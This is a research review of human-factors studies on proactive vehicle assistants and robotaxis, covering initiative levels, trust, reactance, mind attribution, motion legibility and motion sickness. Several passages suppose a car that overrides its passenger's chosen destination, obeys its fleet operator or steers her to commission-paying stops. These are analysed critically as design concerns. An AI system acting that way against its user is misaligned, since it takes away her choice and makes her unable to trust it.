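After each drive, participants rated how mentally demanding the task was and how predictable and useful the assistant was. A program then used the ratings to choose the next version of the assistant, varying its level of initiative, the volume of its alert, the transparency of a symbol on the screen and the glow of the dashboard. The method, multi-objective Bayesian optimisation, keeps a running estimate of how a person would rate each possible version and how uncertain that estimate is. It then tries a version with good predicted ratings or one whose ratings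 are still uncertain. Each participant completed 15 drives in which the level of initiative could change and 13 in which it stayed fixed.

With three ratings, the version that scores best on one may score worse on another, so there may be no single best version. Researchers then look for the Pareto front, the set of versions that no other version beats. One version beats another if it is at least as good on every rating and better on at least one. Suppose a silent assistant is undemanding but not very useful, and a talkative one is more useful but more demanding. Neither beats the other, so both are on the front. A third assistant that is more demanding and less useful than the talkative one is not on the front.

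In the drives where the level could change, the versions on the Pareto front had an average level of 0.634 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5 on the 0 to 4 scale used here. That is halfway between asking for approval and acting unless vetoed. Susak and colleagues describe this as convergence on Level 3.

That description is hard to accept because the values vary so widely. The front included versions at both ends of the scale, and the standard deviation was 0.267. Numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the optimisation raised the average a little and hardly narrowed the spread. It was also easy for a version to reach the front. Across both sets of drives, 214 of the 532 versions did, and a Level 0 assistant could do so just by making few demands on the driver. The result is better evidence that people tolerate a wide range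 of initiative than that they prefer a particular level.

The interviews gave similar results. One participant preferred to be asked, in case they wanted to stop right outside the building. Another thought answering questions while driving could be dangerous, which favours a car that acts without asking. The same person also objected to the £2-an-hour car park, because a driver might prefer to look for free parking on the street. Both objections are reasonable for someone who is driving, but they are difficult to satisfy together.

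Passengers aren't steering, so a question from the vehicle barely disturbs them unless they are asleep or working. Experiments with drivers may therefore overstate how appealing passengers would find a vehicle that acts without asking.

### Could repetition explain the better ratings?

Over the ProVoice drives, participants found the task less demanding and the assistant more predictable and useful. Susak and colleagues credit the optimisation, but repetition alone could have produced much of the improvement. Participants drove the same route with the same parking problem 28 times. Practice makes a simulator easier to handle, and an assistant that always speaks up near the coffee shop becomes easier to anticipate whatever its settings. One participant recalled not knowing, on the early trips, what the assistant would do. Practice is a less obvious explanation for the higher usefulness ratings,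 but people who keep answering the same questions about a changing design may come to expect improvement and rate it higher as a result.

Susak and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities but reply that the ratings did not rise steadily and that the largest changes came when the program switched to a very different version. This is good evidence that participants noticed the versions. It doesn't show that the program caused the upward trend, because people can react to each new version while also growing more comfortable with all of them. The researchers could have separated the two effects by giving some drives, or some participants, randomly chosen versions. If the ratings had risen just as much, repetition would have been the better explanation. The researchers ran no such control and suggest it for future work.

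The missing control also affects the levels on the Pareto front. If people gave higher ratings to whatever came late in the session, versions that the program happened to try late were more likely to reach the front.

A similar problem arises with the 13 drives at a fixed level. The researchers set each participant's level with a questionnaire about how readily they take initiative, which put 14 people at Level 3 and five at Level 2. Ratings of predictability and usefulness were high from the start, which the researchers suggest was because the assistant matched the participants' personalities. But an assistant that stays at one level is more predictable than one that keeps changing, whatever the driver's personality. Nobody received a level that clashed with their questionnaire score, so the experiment cannot show whether the high ratings came from the match or from the consistency.

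### Offers to passengers

The studies with passengers are closer to a robotaxi ride, and their participants were mostly pleased to receive offers. In *Exploring Use Cases and User Perception of a Proactive Voice Assistant* (Mathis, Werner and Widlroither, 2023), 32 people took a simulated business trip of about 40 minutes. After a short stretch of ordinary driving, the car drove itself. Every few minutes, a voice assistant made an offer as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the passenger would like to stop reading for five minutes because the road ahead could cause motion sickness.

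Of 50 comments about the assistant as a whole, 86 per cent were positive. In the rest, participants called it unfamiliar or said they preferred to do things themselves. Some people wanted to choose the topics, including one who never gets motion sick and would have switched off the motion sickness warning. Participants liked being able to accept or decline, and one reported not feeling pushed into anything.

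The researchers tested only offers that people were likely to welcome, as designers would. Five experts proposed ideas, 80 people rated 24 of them online, and only the ten most popular went into the simulator. Help with preparing for a meeting was the most popular. Small talk came near the bottom, and respondents doubted they would use it regularly. Mathis and colleagues also warn that the assistant was a novelty and that people might judge it differently after months of use. Their results show that passengers can enjoy well-chosen offers on a working trip, but not how people would respond to an assistant that had to find out for itself which offers were worth making.

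The timing of a suggestion also affects how acceptable people find it. Piersigilli and Caruso (2026), in *Proactive Artificial Intelligence*, put 28 students in a virtual self-driving car on a sightseeing trip. The car made suggestions about attractions, shops and safety before, during or after the relevant event. For usefulness and acceptability, students rated early suggestions 4.95 out of 7, those during the event 4.74 and late ones 3.98. Trust followed the same order. Suggestions during the event were the most mentally demanding, but the difference from early ones was small enough to be chance.

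The students saw little use in hearing about a viewpoint they had already passed, and late suggestions also lowered their trust in the system. A car that offers to stop at the pharmacy two streets after driving past it wastes the nurse's time and gives her a reason to doubt its next offer. The students answered yes or no to every suggestion, but Piersigilli and Caruso did not analyse the answers, so there is no acceptance rate to compare with the one from Schmidt and colleagues. The students were all between 22 and 26, and probably more at ease with headsets and assistants than most robotaxi passengers.

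There is also evidence from outside cars that an assistant can gain trust by speaking first. In *Was that successful?*, Kraus, Schiller and colleagues (2020) built an assistant for do-it-yourself projects. It tracked what people did with a connected drill driver and started conversations to help them review their work and avoid mistakes. People came to trust it significantly more than a version that only responded.

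That experiment compares an assistant that speaks up with one that waits, so it doesn't establish how much more initiative people would accept. Zepf and colleagues describe related work in which Kraus's group divides proactive dialogue into four levels: none, notification, suggestion and intervention. A conversation about whether a screw is straight falls somewhere in the middle of that range. A person may welcome that conversation but still object if the assistant takes control of the drill.

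### Why people accept suggestions but want to be asked

The drivers in the simulator agreed to nearly three quarters of the suggestions on the five most popular topics, while the drivers in the survey put most functions below Level 2. These results are compatible because the simulated assistant asked before it did anything, and agreeing to a suggestion doesn't mean approving of a car that acts alone. The high acceptance rate applies to Level 2, which was one of the most popular choices in the survey.

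Suppose a car makes 100 suggestions and its passenger wants 74 of them. If the car asks first, she says "no" 26 times and loses a few seconds each time. If it acts alone, she gets 26 things she did not want. She may not mind 26 unwanted weather forecasts, and might even prefer them to 100 questions, but unwanted detours could make her late for work. A 74% success rate can therefore be high enough for the car to act alone in one case and far too low in another. This fits the survey, where people gave the car the most freedom with the weather and the lighting, and less where they saw a risk of harm or embarrassment.

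The right to refuse cannot be the whole explanation, because respondents chose Level 3 only half as often as Level 2, even though passengers can refuse at both levels. The likely reason is that a Level 3 car goes ahead unless the passenger objects. To keep control, the passenger has to listen to every announcement, understand it and react in time, which is demanding for someone who took a robotaxi to avoid having to pay attention.

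Comments from the passengers in Mathis and colleagues' study support this account. Most drivers in Schmidt and colleagues' study wanted a switch for each topic, which also supports it. But other explanations are possible. It is easy to say yes to a polite voice in a simulator, where a detour causes no delay and a petrol stop costs no money. The researchers had also chosen suggestions they expected people to like. And survey respondents were judging bare labels such as "start driving", so they may have imagined something worse than they would have met on the road. If so, people would accept more initiative once they had tried it, which would fit the average of about 2.5 in ProVoice, compared with 1.71 for parking in the survey. But the two studies had different participants and used different measures, and the ProVoice drivers had a reason, which passengers lack, to dislike being asked questions.

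An experiment could separate these explanations by giving passengers the same proposal at Levels 2, 3 and 4 and recording how often they refused or tried to undo it. If passengers become more accepting of initiative with experience, they should do this less over time at every level. If they care about what happens by default, they should continue to prefer Level 2 for costly actions, even after many good guesses. ProVoice included all the levels, but Susak and colleagues reported ratings, not how often drivers rejected a new route.

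### From a parking space to a destination

None of these studies tested a vehicle that chose its own goal. The suggestions about re-routing, petrol and parking helped people finish trips they had already decided to make. A few others, such as the break or the stop at an attraction, would have added a purpose to the trip, but these were inferred goals, and the car left the decision to the person.

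None of the studies examined third-party goals either. Piersigilli and Caruso came closest, because some of the suggestions they tested were commercial recommendations. They reported ratings by the timing of the suggestion and not by its type, so their results don't show whether students accepted a shop recommendation as readily as a safety warning. They also didn't test whether students would feel differently if they learned that the shop had paid for the recommendation. That knowledge could matter more than the level of initiative. A passenger who happily accepts a coffee stop when she thinks the car has noticed her yawning may refuse it when she learns that the café pays a commission.

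Participants also made no real commitments. The car park in ProVoice cost £2 an hour, but no participant had to pay. A car that books a table or buys a ticket spends the passenger's money and may leave her with an obligation to someone else.

A robotaxi company could test the simplest case with its existing cars. It could ask for volunteers among its regular passengers, plan a short stop that suits each person's habits, and vary whether the car asks, announces the stop or just makes it. The passengers would be on real journeys, so an unwanted stop would delay them. To measure acceptance by actual use, the company could record how many passengers objected and how many booked another ride.

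## How do people react to a machine that has aims of its own?

In experiments, people saw robots as more threatening when the robots could ignore orders, and felt uneasy around virtual characters that seemed to think for themselves. But drivers trusted a simulated self-driving car more when it had a name and a voice, so a machine that appears to have a mind doesn't always put people off. These experiments used videos, written stories, virtual reality and one driving simulator. None involved passengers or a vehicle that chose its own goals.

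### Robots that can ignore orders

*Can we control it?* (Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck, 2017) reports the experiment that comes closest to testing how people react to a machine with its own goals. Participants in the United States watched a video of robots performing various tasks. The experiment presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands.

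Participants who saw the supposedly autonomous robots considered robots in general more of a threat to human jobs, resources and safety (realistic threats) and to what makes humans distinctive (identity threats). They also had more negative attitudes toward robots and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat statistically accounted for part of the difference in attitudes, and realistic threats often accounted for more. This suggests people worry more about what a disobedient machine might do to them than about what it implies for human nature. But the study measured the sense of threat without varying it separately, so people who disliked the robots for some other reason may also have rated them as more threatening.

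These results concern attitudes to robots in general, not willingness to use the robots in the video. They also don't show whether people object to a machine's aims or to its refusal to obey. A car that ignores its passenger to follow the fleet operator's orders is also "able to disregard human commands", in this case the passenger's. Złotowski and colleagues may therefore have measured how people feel about losing authority over a machine, whatever its aims.

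*Robocalypse?* found a milder reaction to autonomy among 163 German university students, who read about a robot called VIVA that had either high or low autonomy. The study predicted that high autonomy would strengthen both favourable and unfavourable opinions. Students said they felt more torn about the more autonomous robot, but they didn't report more conflicting thoughts and feelings about it. The difference in how torn they felt was no longer statistically significant once a control variable was added, so it is weak evidence that autonomy itself made students feel torn.

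### Control over the situation

In *Stay back, clever thing!* (Liebold, Ohler and Stein, 2019), 125 laboratory participants met a virtual-reality character that they took to be a fully autonomous system for assessing personality. The paper proposes that people feel threatened by such a system because of an immediate concern about physical safety and control over the situation, and a more abstract concern about human uniqueness. Feeling threatened then makes them less willing to accept the technology.

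They tested this with a path analysis, which checks whether the correlations in the data fit a proposed chain of causes. Situational control and attitudes to human uniqueness both predicted how threatened people felt, and people who felt more threatened had a stronger aversion to the system. The data fit the model, but they would also fit some other models. A participant who found the character creepy for any reason might afterwards remember having less control. And many people would be uneasy if any stranger, even a human, judged their personality.

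An earlier experiment by Stein and Ohler gives better evidence about causes. According to Digital Trends, 92 people put on headsets and watched the same scene of avatars making small talk. The researchers told four groups different things about whether humans controlled the avatars and where the conversation came from. Participants reported unease when they believed the avatars were relatively intelligent. Since everyone saw the same scene, the unease must have come from what they believed about it. But the avatars weren't doing anything to the participants, so the experiment shows discomfort with machine intelligence and is weak evidence of how people react to losing control to it.

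### Does reactance explain the hostility?

According to the theory of reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966, when something threatens a freedom that people believe they have, they become motivated to get it back. They may insist on the option they have lost, find it more attractive than before, or turn against whoever took it away. Bus passengers don't expect to choose the route, so the theory doesn't predict that they will resent having no say in it. But a robotaxi passenger who has just entered an address thinks she has chosen where to go, and a car that drives somewhere else takes that choice away.

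Reactance could make people reject a goal that suits them. The nurse may need her prescription and still be annoyed when the car pulls up at the pharmacy. She might even refuse to get out and collect it, which would make no sense if she only cared about saving time.

The experiments on autonomous machines fit this theory loosely. Złotowski and colleagues' participants turned against robots and robotics research, as people might turn against the source of a restriction. But they had only watched a video, and no robot had overruled them. They may have imagined being overruled later, or simply concluded that a machine nobody can stop is dangerous. The second explanation doesn't depend on the theory, and it would also explain why threats to jobs, resources and safety accounted for much of the hostility. Liebold and colleagues tie situational control to physical safety, so their findings have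 the same two explanations.

A passenger who objects to a detour out of fear should calm down when she learns that the new destination is harmless and that she can get home. If she objects out of reactance, because the car took away her choice, that reassurance won't help much, and she will still want to go to her original destination. None of these researchers measured whether people tried to regain a lost choice, which is the behaviour that would best reveal reactance. The passengers in Mathis and colleagues' simulator liked being able to decline offers, which is consistent with reactance, but people can value a right to refuse without feeling it. Reactance is a plausible account of how passengers would respond to an overruled destination, but these experiments have not confirmed it.

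### Seeing a mind in an unpredictable machine

People often say that a faulty computer has a mind of its own. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) argues that this is partly because people want to understand and predict a machine that behaves unexpectedly. They know more about human minds than about the machine's workings, so they explain its behaviour with intentions and desires, which makes the machine feel more predictable.

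The researchers began with two surveys of students. In the first, with 49 students, those whose computers gave them trouble more often were more inclined to say that the computer appeared to have a mind of its own (correlation 0.52). In the second, with 63, they were also more inclined to say that it behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (0.34). Four experiments then varied how unpredictable a machine was or how much people wanted to predict it. Higher numbers mean that participants saw more of a mind in the machine.

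| Experiment | Comparison | Average rating of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of 30 gadgets, 32 people | Unpredictable or predictable | 2.02 or 1.69, on a scale from 1 to 7 |
| Similar gadgets, rated in a brain scanner, 23 people | Unpredictable or predictable | 2.73 or 1.58, from 1 to 5 |
| A robot answering yes-or-no questions, 55 museum visitors | Half yes and half no, mostly yes, or mostly no | 1.87, 1.57 or 1.26, from 1 to 5 |
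| Videos of a household robot, 63 people | Paid to predict its next action, or not asked to predict it | 2.20 or 1.65, from 1 to 7 |

The results were all in the direction the theory predicts, but the ratings were low. The scales started at 1, for "not at all", so most people saw little mind even in the unpredictable machines. In the third experiment, the robot that said yes and no equally often scored higher than the other two taken together, but the difference between it and the robot that mostly said yes was small enough to be due to chance.

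Waytz and colleagues used brain scans to check whether people were speaking figuratively. When participants rated unpredictable gadgets, they showed more activity in a part of the frontal lobe involved in thinking about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues acknowledge that this region has also been linked to reward and prediction errors. They reply that the activity was connected with a wider network involved in social thinking, which makes their interpretation more likely but doesn't rule out the others.

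The gadget experiment varied control along with predictability. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that makes it hard to keep pressing snooze. In the predictable version, the owner could program it either to run away or jump on top of them. In the unpredictable version, it did one or the other, and the owner had no say. Participants rated their control over the predictable gadgets at 5.11 out of 7 and over the unpredictable ones at 2.85. The lack of control could therefore have made people see a mind in the machine. An earlier experiment that Waytz and colleagues describe supports this possibility. People who had no control over a set of moving marbles used more language about intentions to describe them than people who could control them (Barrett and Johnson, 2003).

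In the last experiment, 42 people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes, with instructions to think of two of these in human terms and two objectively. They felt that they understood and could predict the humanised ones better. The experiment measured only this feeling, not whether their predictions were right. A passenger who decides that her car "likes the sea" may feel that she understands it and still be unable to predict where it will take her.

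In *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, Waytz and Young (2014) propose that people who want to predict someone or something attend to its capacity to plan and act, while people who want company attend to its capacity to feel. If so, a passenger whose car takes an unexpected turn will wonder what it intends to do before she wonders what it feels.

Passengers may believe that a car has chosen its own goal when it has only misheard the address or is following the fleet operator's order. They may then argue with the car about its supposed goal, or blame it for a decision that the operator made.

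### When an apparent mind increases trust

People did not consistently dislike the machines in which they saw more of a mind. They rated the unpredictable gadgets as less attractive than the predictable ones (2.77 against 3.44 out of 7) and less efficient (3.34 against 4.11), but visitors to the museum liked the robot equally well however it answered. Waytz and colleagues suggest that people's reactions depend on what the machine is for. People may dislike a tool with a mind of its own, while with a pet or a friend, liking and seeing a mind may go together. A car used for commuting is mostly a tool, so passengers may dislike one that seems to have a mind of its own.

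The strongest contrary evidence comes from a driving-simulator experiment with 100 people, which Waytz, Heafner and Epley reported in *The Mind in the Machine* in 2014. One group drove a normal car. A second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and a third had the same car with a name, Iris, and a recorded female voice. After one drive, participants answered questions about the car. On the next, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash designed to be unavoidable. The researchers recorded heart rates and asked other people to judge from videos how startled each participant looked.

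Participants trusted Iris more than the nameless self-driving car on a combined measure, by 0.48 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people), which is usually considered a medium-sized difference. Most of it came from how calmly people reacted to the crash, where the difference was 0.68 standard deviations. Their answers to the questions about trust did not differ significantly between the two cars, and neither did how much they liked them.

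The design also leaves some doubt about why people stayed calmer. In the nameless car, the experimenter explained what the car could do and what was about to happen. In the other car, Iris gave almost the same explanations. Hearing them from the car may have mattered more than its name or gender. The questions about the car's mind were also close to questions about its driving. Participants rated how smart it was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route, so people who gave high ratings unsurprisingly also trusted it to drive.

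Waytz, Heafner and Epley used "trust" to mean confidence in the car's competence, which is narrower than willingness to rely on a car whose goals might differ from the passenger's. They point out that, by the same reasoning, a robot built to kill should seem "more lethal and sinister" if it appears able to think. Iris did what the driver wanted, so its apparent intelligence was reassuring. If Iris had set off for the coast against the driver's wishes, the same intelligence might have been worrying, because it would have helped the car get there.

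The experiment also measured blame with questions about who was responsible for the crash and who deserved punishment. People blamed the self-driving cars and their makers more than the ordinary car, but they blamed Iris less than the nameless self-driving car, by 0.44 standard deviations. The other driver had plainly caused the crash, so people had good reason to excuse a competent car. They would have no such reason to excuse a car that made a nurse miss her shift by choosing to go to the beach, and they might blame it more if it seemed to have a mind.

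In a 2026 experiment, Vonasch and co-authors had people read about a human or one of five robots offering a free parking spot. In one version, the offer also came with an unexplained $10, which led participants to attribute more mind to the human or robot making it. Earlier work had found that people suspect hidden risks or ulterior motives when an offer is too generous, even when it comes from a robot, though they are less suspicious of robots than of humans.

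A passenger whose car offers her a free coffee stop without explanation might likewise wonder about its motives. Together, the experiments suggest that people welcome a machine that seems to have a mind when they think it is working for them, and become wary when they don't know what its aims are. That would explain why they trusted Iris and disliked the uncontrollable gadgets. This explanation is still a guess, because nobody varied both a car's apparent intelligence and its loyalty to the passenger in the same experiment.

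### Surprises that people ask for

Some unpredictability can be enjoyable. Waytz and Norton (2014), in a newspaper opinion piece, describe people whose interactions with a robot deteriorated when it behaved predictably. They suggest that unpredictability holds people's attention by making them want to understand the robot better. They expect people to prefer predictable robots for routine tasks and somewhat unpredictable ones for emotional jobs. A commute is a routine task, while a drive on a free afternoon might benefit from a surprise. But keeping someone interested in a conversation is much easier than getting them to enjoy an unexpected destination, because a dull or odd reply has little effect on them.

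Travel companies sell trips to destinations that customers learn only after paying. These customers like the idea of someone else choosing for them, but they chose to be surprised and usually know the price and the dates. If the nurse gets into a car on Saturday and says "surprise me", the car serves her goal of going somewhere new, and the beach is a means to it. Even if she loved the trip, it would be poor evidence that she would accept a car with goals of its own.

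Reactance theory also predicts that passengers will react differently to a surprise destination if they asked for one. A passenger who asks the car to choose still feels that the choice was hers, so the car hasn't taken it from her. She could enjoy a drive to the beach that would have angered her if she hadn't asked for a surprise. Researchers do not appear to have tested this with passengers, for instance by comparing reactions to the same scenic detour with and without advance agreement.

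Agreeing to a surprise is harder than agreeing to an ordinary stop, because telling the passenger the details would spoil it. She can still agree to limits, such as being home by six, spending no more than £20 and staying off motorways. If she says "surprise me" on Saturday, she hasn't agreed to a surprise on her way to work on Monday. She also hasn't clearly agreed to visit a café that pays the operator a commission, even if the café is within her budget. When she agreed not to know the destination, she probably assumed that the car would choose it for her benefit.

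### From a video to the back seat

A passenger has more to lose than someone watching a video. She may be late or not know the area, and she can't get out until the car stops. If people dislike autonomous machines because they lose control, videos and written stories probably understate how strongly a passenger would react to a car that overruled her. Even the drivers in the simulator were safe, and they chose to give up control by pressing a button to hand over the steering and speed.

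Other features of the experiments probably exaggerate the reaction. Telling people that a robot can "disregard human commands" invites them to think of films about robot uprisings, especially if they know nothing else about it. A real passenger would know that the car had got her to work on time for months. A car may also pose less of a threat to human uniqueness, because it doesn't look like a person. In an earlier experiment by Livingstone, Bartneck and colleagues, people watched a robot that could supposedly outperform humans, and they found robots more threatening if the one they watched was a very humanlike android than if it looked less human. But the threats to jobs and safety, which often mattered more in Złotowski and colleagues' experiment, don't depend on a humanlike body.

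Many people's opinions of robots come from videos. In *I saw it on YouTube*, Kuster studied how 160 people responded to videos of robot abuse and asked how far the public's view of robots still reflects a lack of everyday experience. People with no experience of robots can judge only the description or footage. Regular robotaxi passengers can draw on their own rides, so their views may be more stable and more specific to cars.

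But experience might not prepare passengers for a car that expresses a wish. The Next Web (2018) described an experiment in which a robot protested after either a friendly conversation or a purely practical one. The suggested explanation for people's reactions was that the friendly conversation had got them used to personal statements from the robot, whereas after the practical one the protest was the first they had heard. Most dealings with a robotaxi are practical. A passenger who has heard only arrival times and seat belt reminders would have little to help her make sense of a sudden announcement that the car would rather go to the coast.

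## What does a passenger lose when the vehicle is hard to predict?

A passenger who can't tell what a vehicle will do next has to keep watching it, which defeats much of the purpose of being driven. She is also more likely to feel sick, and if she can neither predict the vehicle nor stop it, she may feel helpless. If she also doesn't know its goal, an ordinary turn can alarm her. The evidence comes from research on trust in machines, a formal model of robot movement, experiments on motion sickness, surveys, and reports about driverless cars in and around San Francisco. People in the motion sickness experiments and in one robotaxi ride were moved without steering, as passengers are, but the surveys asked drivers or the general public. None of the vehicles chose its own goal.

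### Knowing what a machine does and what it is for

In 1987 the psychologist Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in machines develops much as trust between people does. She borrowed three stages from research on couples. A person first notices that a partner's behaviour is predictable, then concludes that the partner is dependable, and finally has faith in how the partner will act in new situations. Muir also drew on the sociologist Bernard Barber, who argued that trusting people who have power over us includes expecting them to put our interests before their own. A machine can be predictable and still fail that expectation. An owner behind on her payments who had read Ford's patent application for a car that repossesses itself could predict each step the car would take against her, but she would have no reason to expect it to put her interests first.

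Muir and Neville Moray tested the theory in 1996 with people who operated a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even when the plant's output did not suffer. The less they trusted the automation, the more they monitored it. The stages did not occur in the expected order, though. In a 2015 review, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir noted that trust in machines often starts with faith and depends on predictability only later. That makes sense for a first robotaxi ride, since a new passenger has no past rides to judge by.

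Muir and Moray also found that distrust of one function spread to other functions of the same component, but not to a separate component. A passenger probably thinks of a car as one machine. If so, a strange choice of destination could make her doubt its braking too, even though different software may control each.

In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable (quoted in Ayoub, Yang and Zhou, 2020, *Modeling Dispositional and Initial learned Trust in Automated Vehicles*). They based trust on three kinds of information: what the machine does, including how reliably and predictably it does it (performance), how it works (process), and why somebody built it (purpose).

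A passenger needs to know a car's purpose to judge how far she can rely on its past performance. Suppose the nurse has taken 200 rides to the hospital without a surprise. She can expect the next one to go the same way as long as the car's purpose is still to take people where they ask. If the company then gives the car a lasting motive to see new roads, those 200 rides become much weaker evidence, because the car had a different purpose when it made them. She would not notice the change while the car kept driving to the hospital, which it may do for weeks.

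A passenger can also trust someone whose behaviour she can't predict. A good taxi driver may take back streets she has never seen, and she doesn't mind because she knows he is trying to get her to her destination. A car with its own goals takes away this reassurance. By Lee and See's definition, she could trust it only as far as she expected its goals to help with hers.

### What the surveys measure

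Surveys have linked predictability to trust, but they usually measure it together with something else. In 2015 Jong Kyu Choi and Yong Gu Ji published a survey of 552 drivers that included "system transparency", or how well people can predict and understand what a self-driving car does. Drivers who expected more transparency trusted the cars more, and those who trusted them more were more willing to use them. Because the survey combined prediction and understanding, it can't show how each relates to trust. A passenger may know that her car always slows down before a certain bridge without knowing why. She may also understand how it picks a route but be unable to guess which one it will take today. The survey also measured what drivers expected of self-driving cars, which hardly any of them could have ridden in.

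Some questionnaires count predictability as part of trust, so people who find a car predictable will score higher on trust by definition. Ayoub and colleagues describe one from 2010, by Miller and Perkins, that treats predictability as one of five components of trust, along with competence, dependability, consistency and confidence.

Ayoub and colleagues surveyed 1,054 people in the United States and used their answers to predict how much each would trust an autonomous vehicle. They asked about risks, benefits, knowledge of the technology, feelings while driving, and whether respondents would let a child ride alone, but not whether respondents thought they could tell what the vehicle would do. (The "predictability" in the paper's full title refers to how well the computer model predicted people's answers.) Drivers in ProVoice rated an assistant's predictability after using it, but only for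 when it would speak and how it would help with parking, and practice may have raised their ratings.

### From a goal to a movement and back

Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa gave predictability and legibility separate mathematical definitions in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer can infer the goal by watching the motion.

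The observer expects the robot to reach its goal at the lowest cost, which might be measured in time, distance or effort. A movement becomes less predictable as its cost rises above that minimum. In the simplest version, its predictability score is proportional to exp(−cost), so each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

To infer a goal, the observer uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | movement so far) ∝ P(movement so far | goal) × P(goal)

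The last term is the prior, or how likely the observer thought the goal was before the robot moved. The term before it measures how well the movement fits that goal. Dragan and her co-authors approximate it as exp(−extra cost). To find the extra cost, they add the cost of the movement so far to the lowest possible cost of finishing from there, then subtract the lowest possible cost of the whole journey. A movement is legible if the observer's belief in the true goal becomes strong early. Its legibility score is the average of that belief over the whole movement, with more weight on the early moments.

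A movement can be predictable without being legible, or the reverse. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the left of two cups that stand side by side. If it moves straight towards the cup, its movement is predictable to an observer who knows the goal, but for the first half of the movement it could be reaching for either cup. Swinging out to the left takes a longer path and looks odd to someone who already knows the goal, but it lets everyone else work out the goal sooner. Dragan and her co-authors compared both kinds of movement in videos of a dot, a robot and a person, and found that exaggerated movements generally revealed the goal earlier. In a follow-up published in 2015, people who worked beside a robot arm cooperated with it more smoothly when its movements were legible than when they were only predictable.

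A car has less room than an arm to exaggerate its movements, because it has to stay in its lane. It can still signal early or move to the left lane well before a left turn. Unlike the observers in these experiments, passengers are inside the vehicle and may be reading.

### A left turn on the way home

Suppose the nurse is riding home from a night shift and the car turns left at a junction. The turn adds two minutes to the best route home and none to the best route to a charger. If each destination is weighted by e⁻ᵗ, where t is the number of minutes the turn adds, home gets a weight of e⁻², or about 0.135, and the charger gets a weight of 1.

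In an ordinary robotaxi she might start out 95 per cent sure that the car is going home, since that is the address she entered. After the turn, her belief should be:

0.95 × 0.135 / (0.95 × 0.135 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 0.72

Now suppose she is in a car that she knows chooses its own goals, and at the start she thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that it is taking her home. After the same turn, she puts the chance at 12 per cent. The table also includes a second turn, which adds another two minutes to the trip home and again adds no time to the trip to the charger.

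| | Belief in home, ordinary car | Belief in home, car known to choose its goals |
|---|---|---|
| Before the turn | 95% | 50% |
| After one left turn | 72% | 12% |
| After a second such turn | 26% | 2% |

The turn is equally strong evidence in both cars, dividing the odds that the nurse is going home by about 7.4. Her beliefs after the turn differ because they differed before it. In the ordinary car she still thinks she is probably going home and may go back to her phone, but in the other car she has good reason to think she isn't going home. The ordinary car would have to waste almost five minutes before she became as doubtful as she is in the other car.

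The turn is less surprising in the car that chooses its goals. By the same arithmetic, it was about three times as likely there, because the nurse already thought the charger was a real possibility. The conclusion she draws from the turn alarms her. A passenger could get used to unexpected turns in such a car and still never be sure where she was going.

The percentages depend on invented numbers. If each minute counted half as much, her confidence that the car was going home would fall to 87 per cent in the ordinary car and 27 per cent in the other. The model also allows only two destinations, whereas a real passenger could suspect many others or think of an innocent explanation. If a closed road made the left turn the best way home, the turn would not be evidence that the car was going to the charger. But a passenger who has learned that her car sometimes picks its own destination will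 probably be slower to consider such an explanation.

### Motion that the body expects

Passengers can get sick when they can't anticipate a vehicle's movement. In 1991, Arnon Rolnick and Robert Lubow put 22 pairs of people through a nauseating rotation. One person in each pair controlled the rotation, and the other went through the same motion without any control. Those in control reported fewer symptoms, which may help explain why drivers seldom get carsick. But they also knew when each movement was coming, so the experiment did not separate the effect of control from the effect of anticipation.

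Ouren Kuiper and colleagues separated the effects of predictability and control in *Knowing What's Coming: Unpredictable Motion Causes More Motion Sickness* (2020) by giving nobody control. Seventeen people sat on a sled that moved along a 40-metre rail in three 15-minute sessions. In one session the sled moved at regular intervals and in a consistent direction. In another the direction varied, and in the third the timing did. All three used identical blocks of motion, so the sled's movements were no more violent in one than in another. People felt worse after each unpredictable session than after the predictable one. The sample was small, but everyone took part in all three sessions, so differences in how easily people get sick can't explain the result.

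In a second experiment that year, Kuiper's group played sounds to people on the sled, who felt less sick when the sounds indicated the direction and timing of its next movement than when they didn't. Vibrations worked less well in a study by Adrie Reuten and colleagues (2023), which gave people on a sled a vibrating cue up to three seconds before it moved. Sickness did not fall significantly, although participants said the cues helped.

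These experiments concern the next few seconds of movement, not the destination. A car that chose its own goal would affect motion sickness mainly by making it harder for the passenger to anticipate turns from memory. On her usual way home, the nurse may expect the sharp bend after the school even with her eyes closed, but she couldn't do that on a road she hadn't expected to take. This effect is probably small compared with that of abrupt braking.

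### Unexplained stops in San Francisco

People outside driverless cars also have to predict them, and many in San Francisco have complained that they can't. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (Nordhoff, 2023) analysed 325 comments sent to the California Public Utilities Commission between February 2020 and August 2023, while the commission was considering whether to let companies charge for driverless rides in the city. Most commenters seem to have encountered the cars in traffic or on foot, and only a few had ridden in one.

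A computer count of the 2,283 sentences in the comments found 26 about unpredictability, compared with 76 about dangerous encounters, 76 about the lack of communication such as eye contact or gestures, and 52 about congestion. The method almost certainly missed some sentences about unpredictability, so it may be a more common complaint than these figures show. The program counted a sentence only if it contained at least two terms from a list for that theme. It found none about illegal driving, although Nordhoff quotes people who complained about cars running a red light and a stop sign. The lists also shared general words such as "unsafe" and "crash", which makes the themes hard to tell apart.

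One commenter described "unexpected, reasonless stops" in the middle of the road. Something probably triggered the stops, such as an object the software had detected or misread, but the person watching could not see what it was. Another commenter wrote that sudden stops made other vehicles move more erratically too.

A third complained that the cars would signal one way and then go the other. In Dragan's terms this is a failure of legibility, and a false signal is worse than none because it makes the observer confident about the wrong goal. A passenger would have the same problem if a screen showed her home address while the car was driving to a charger.

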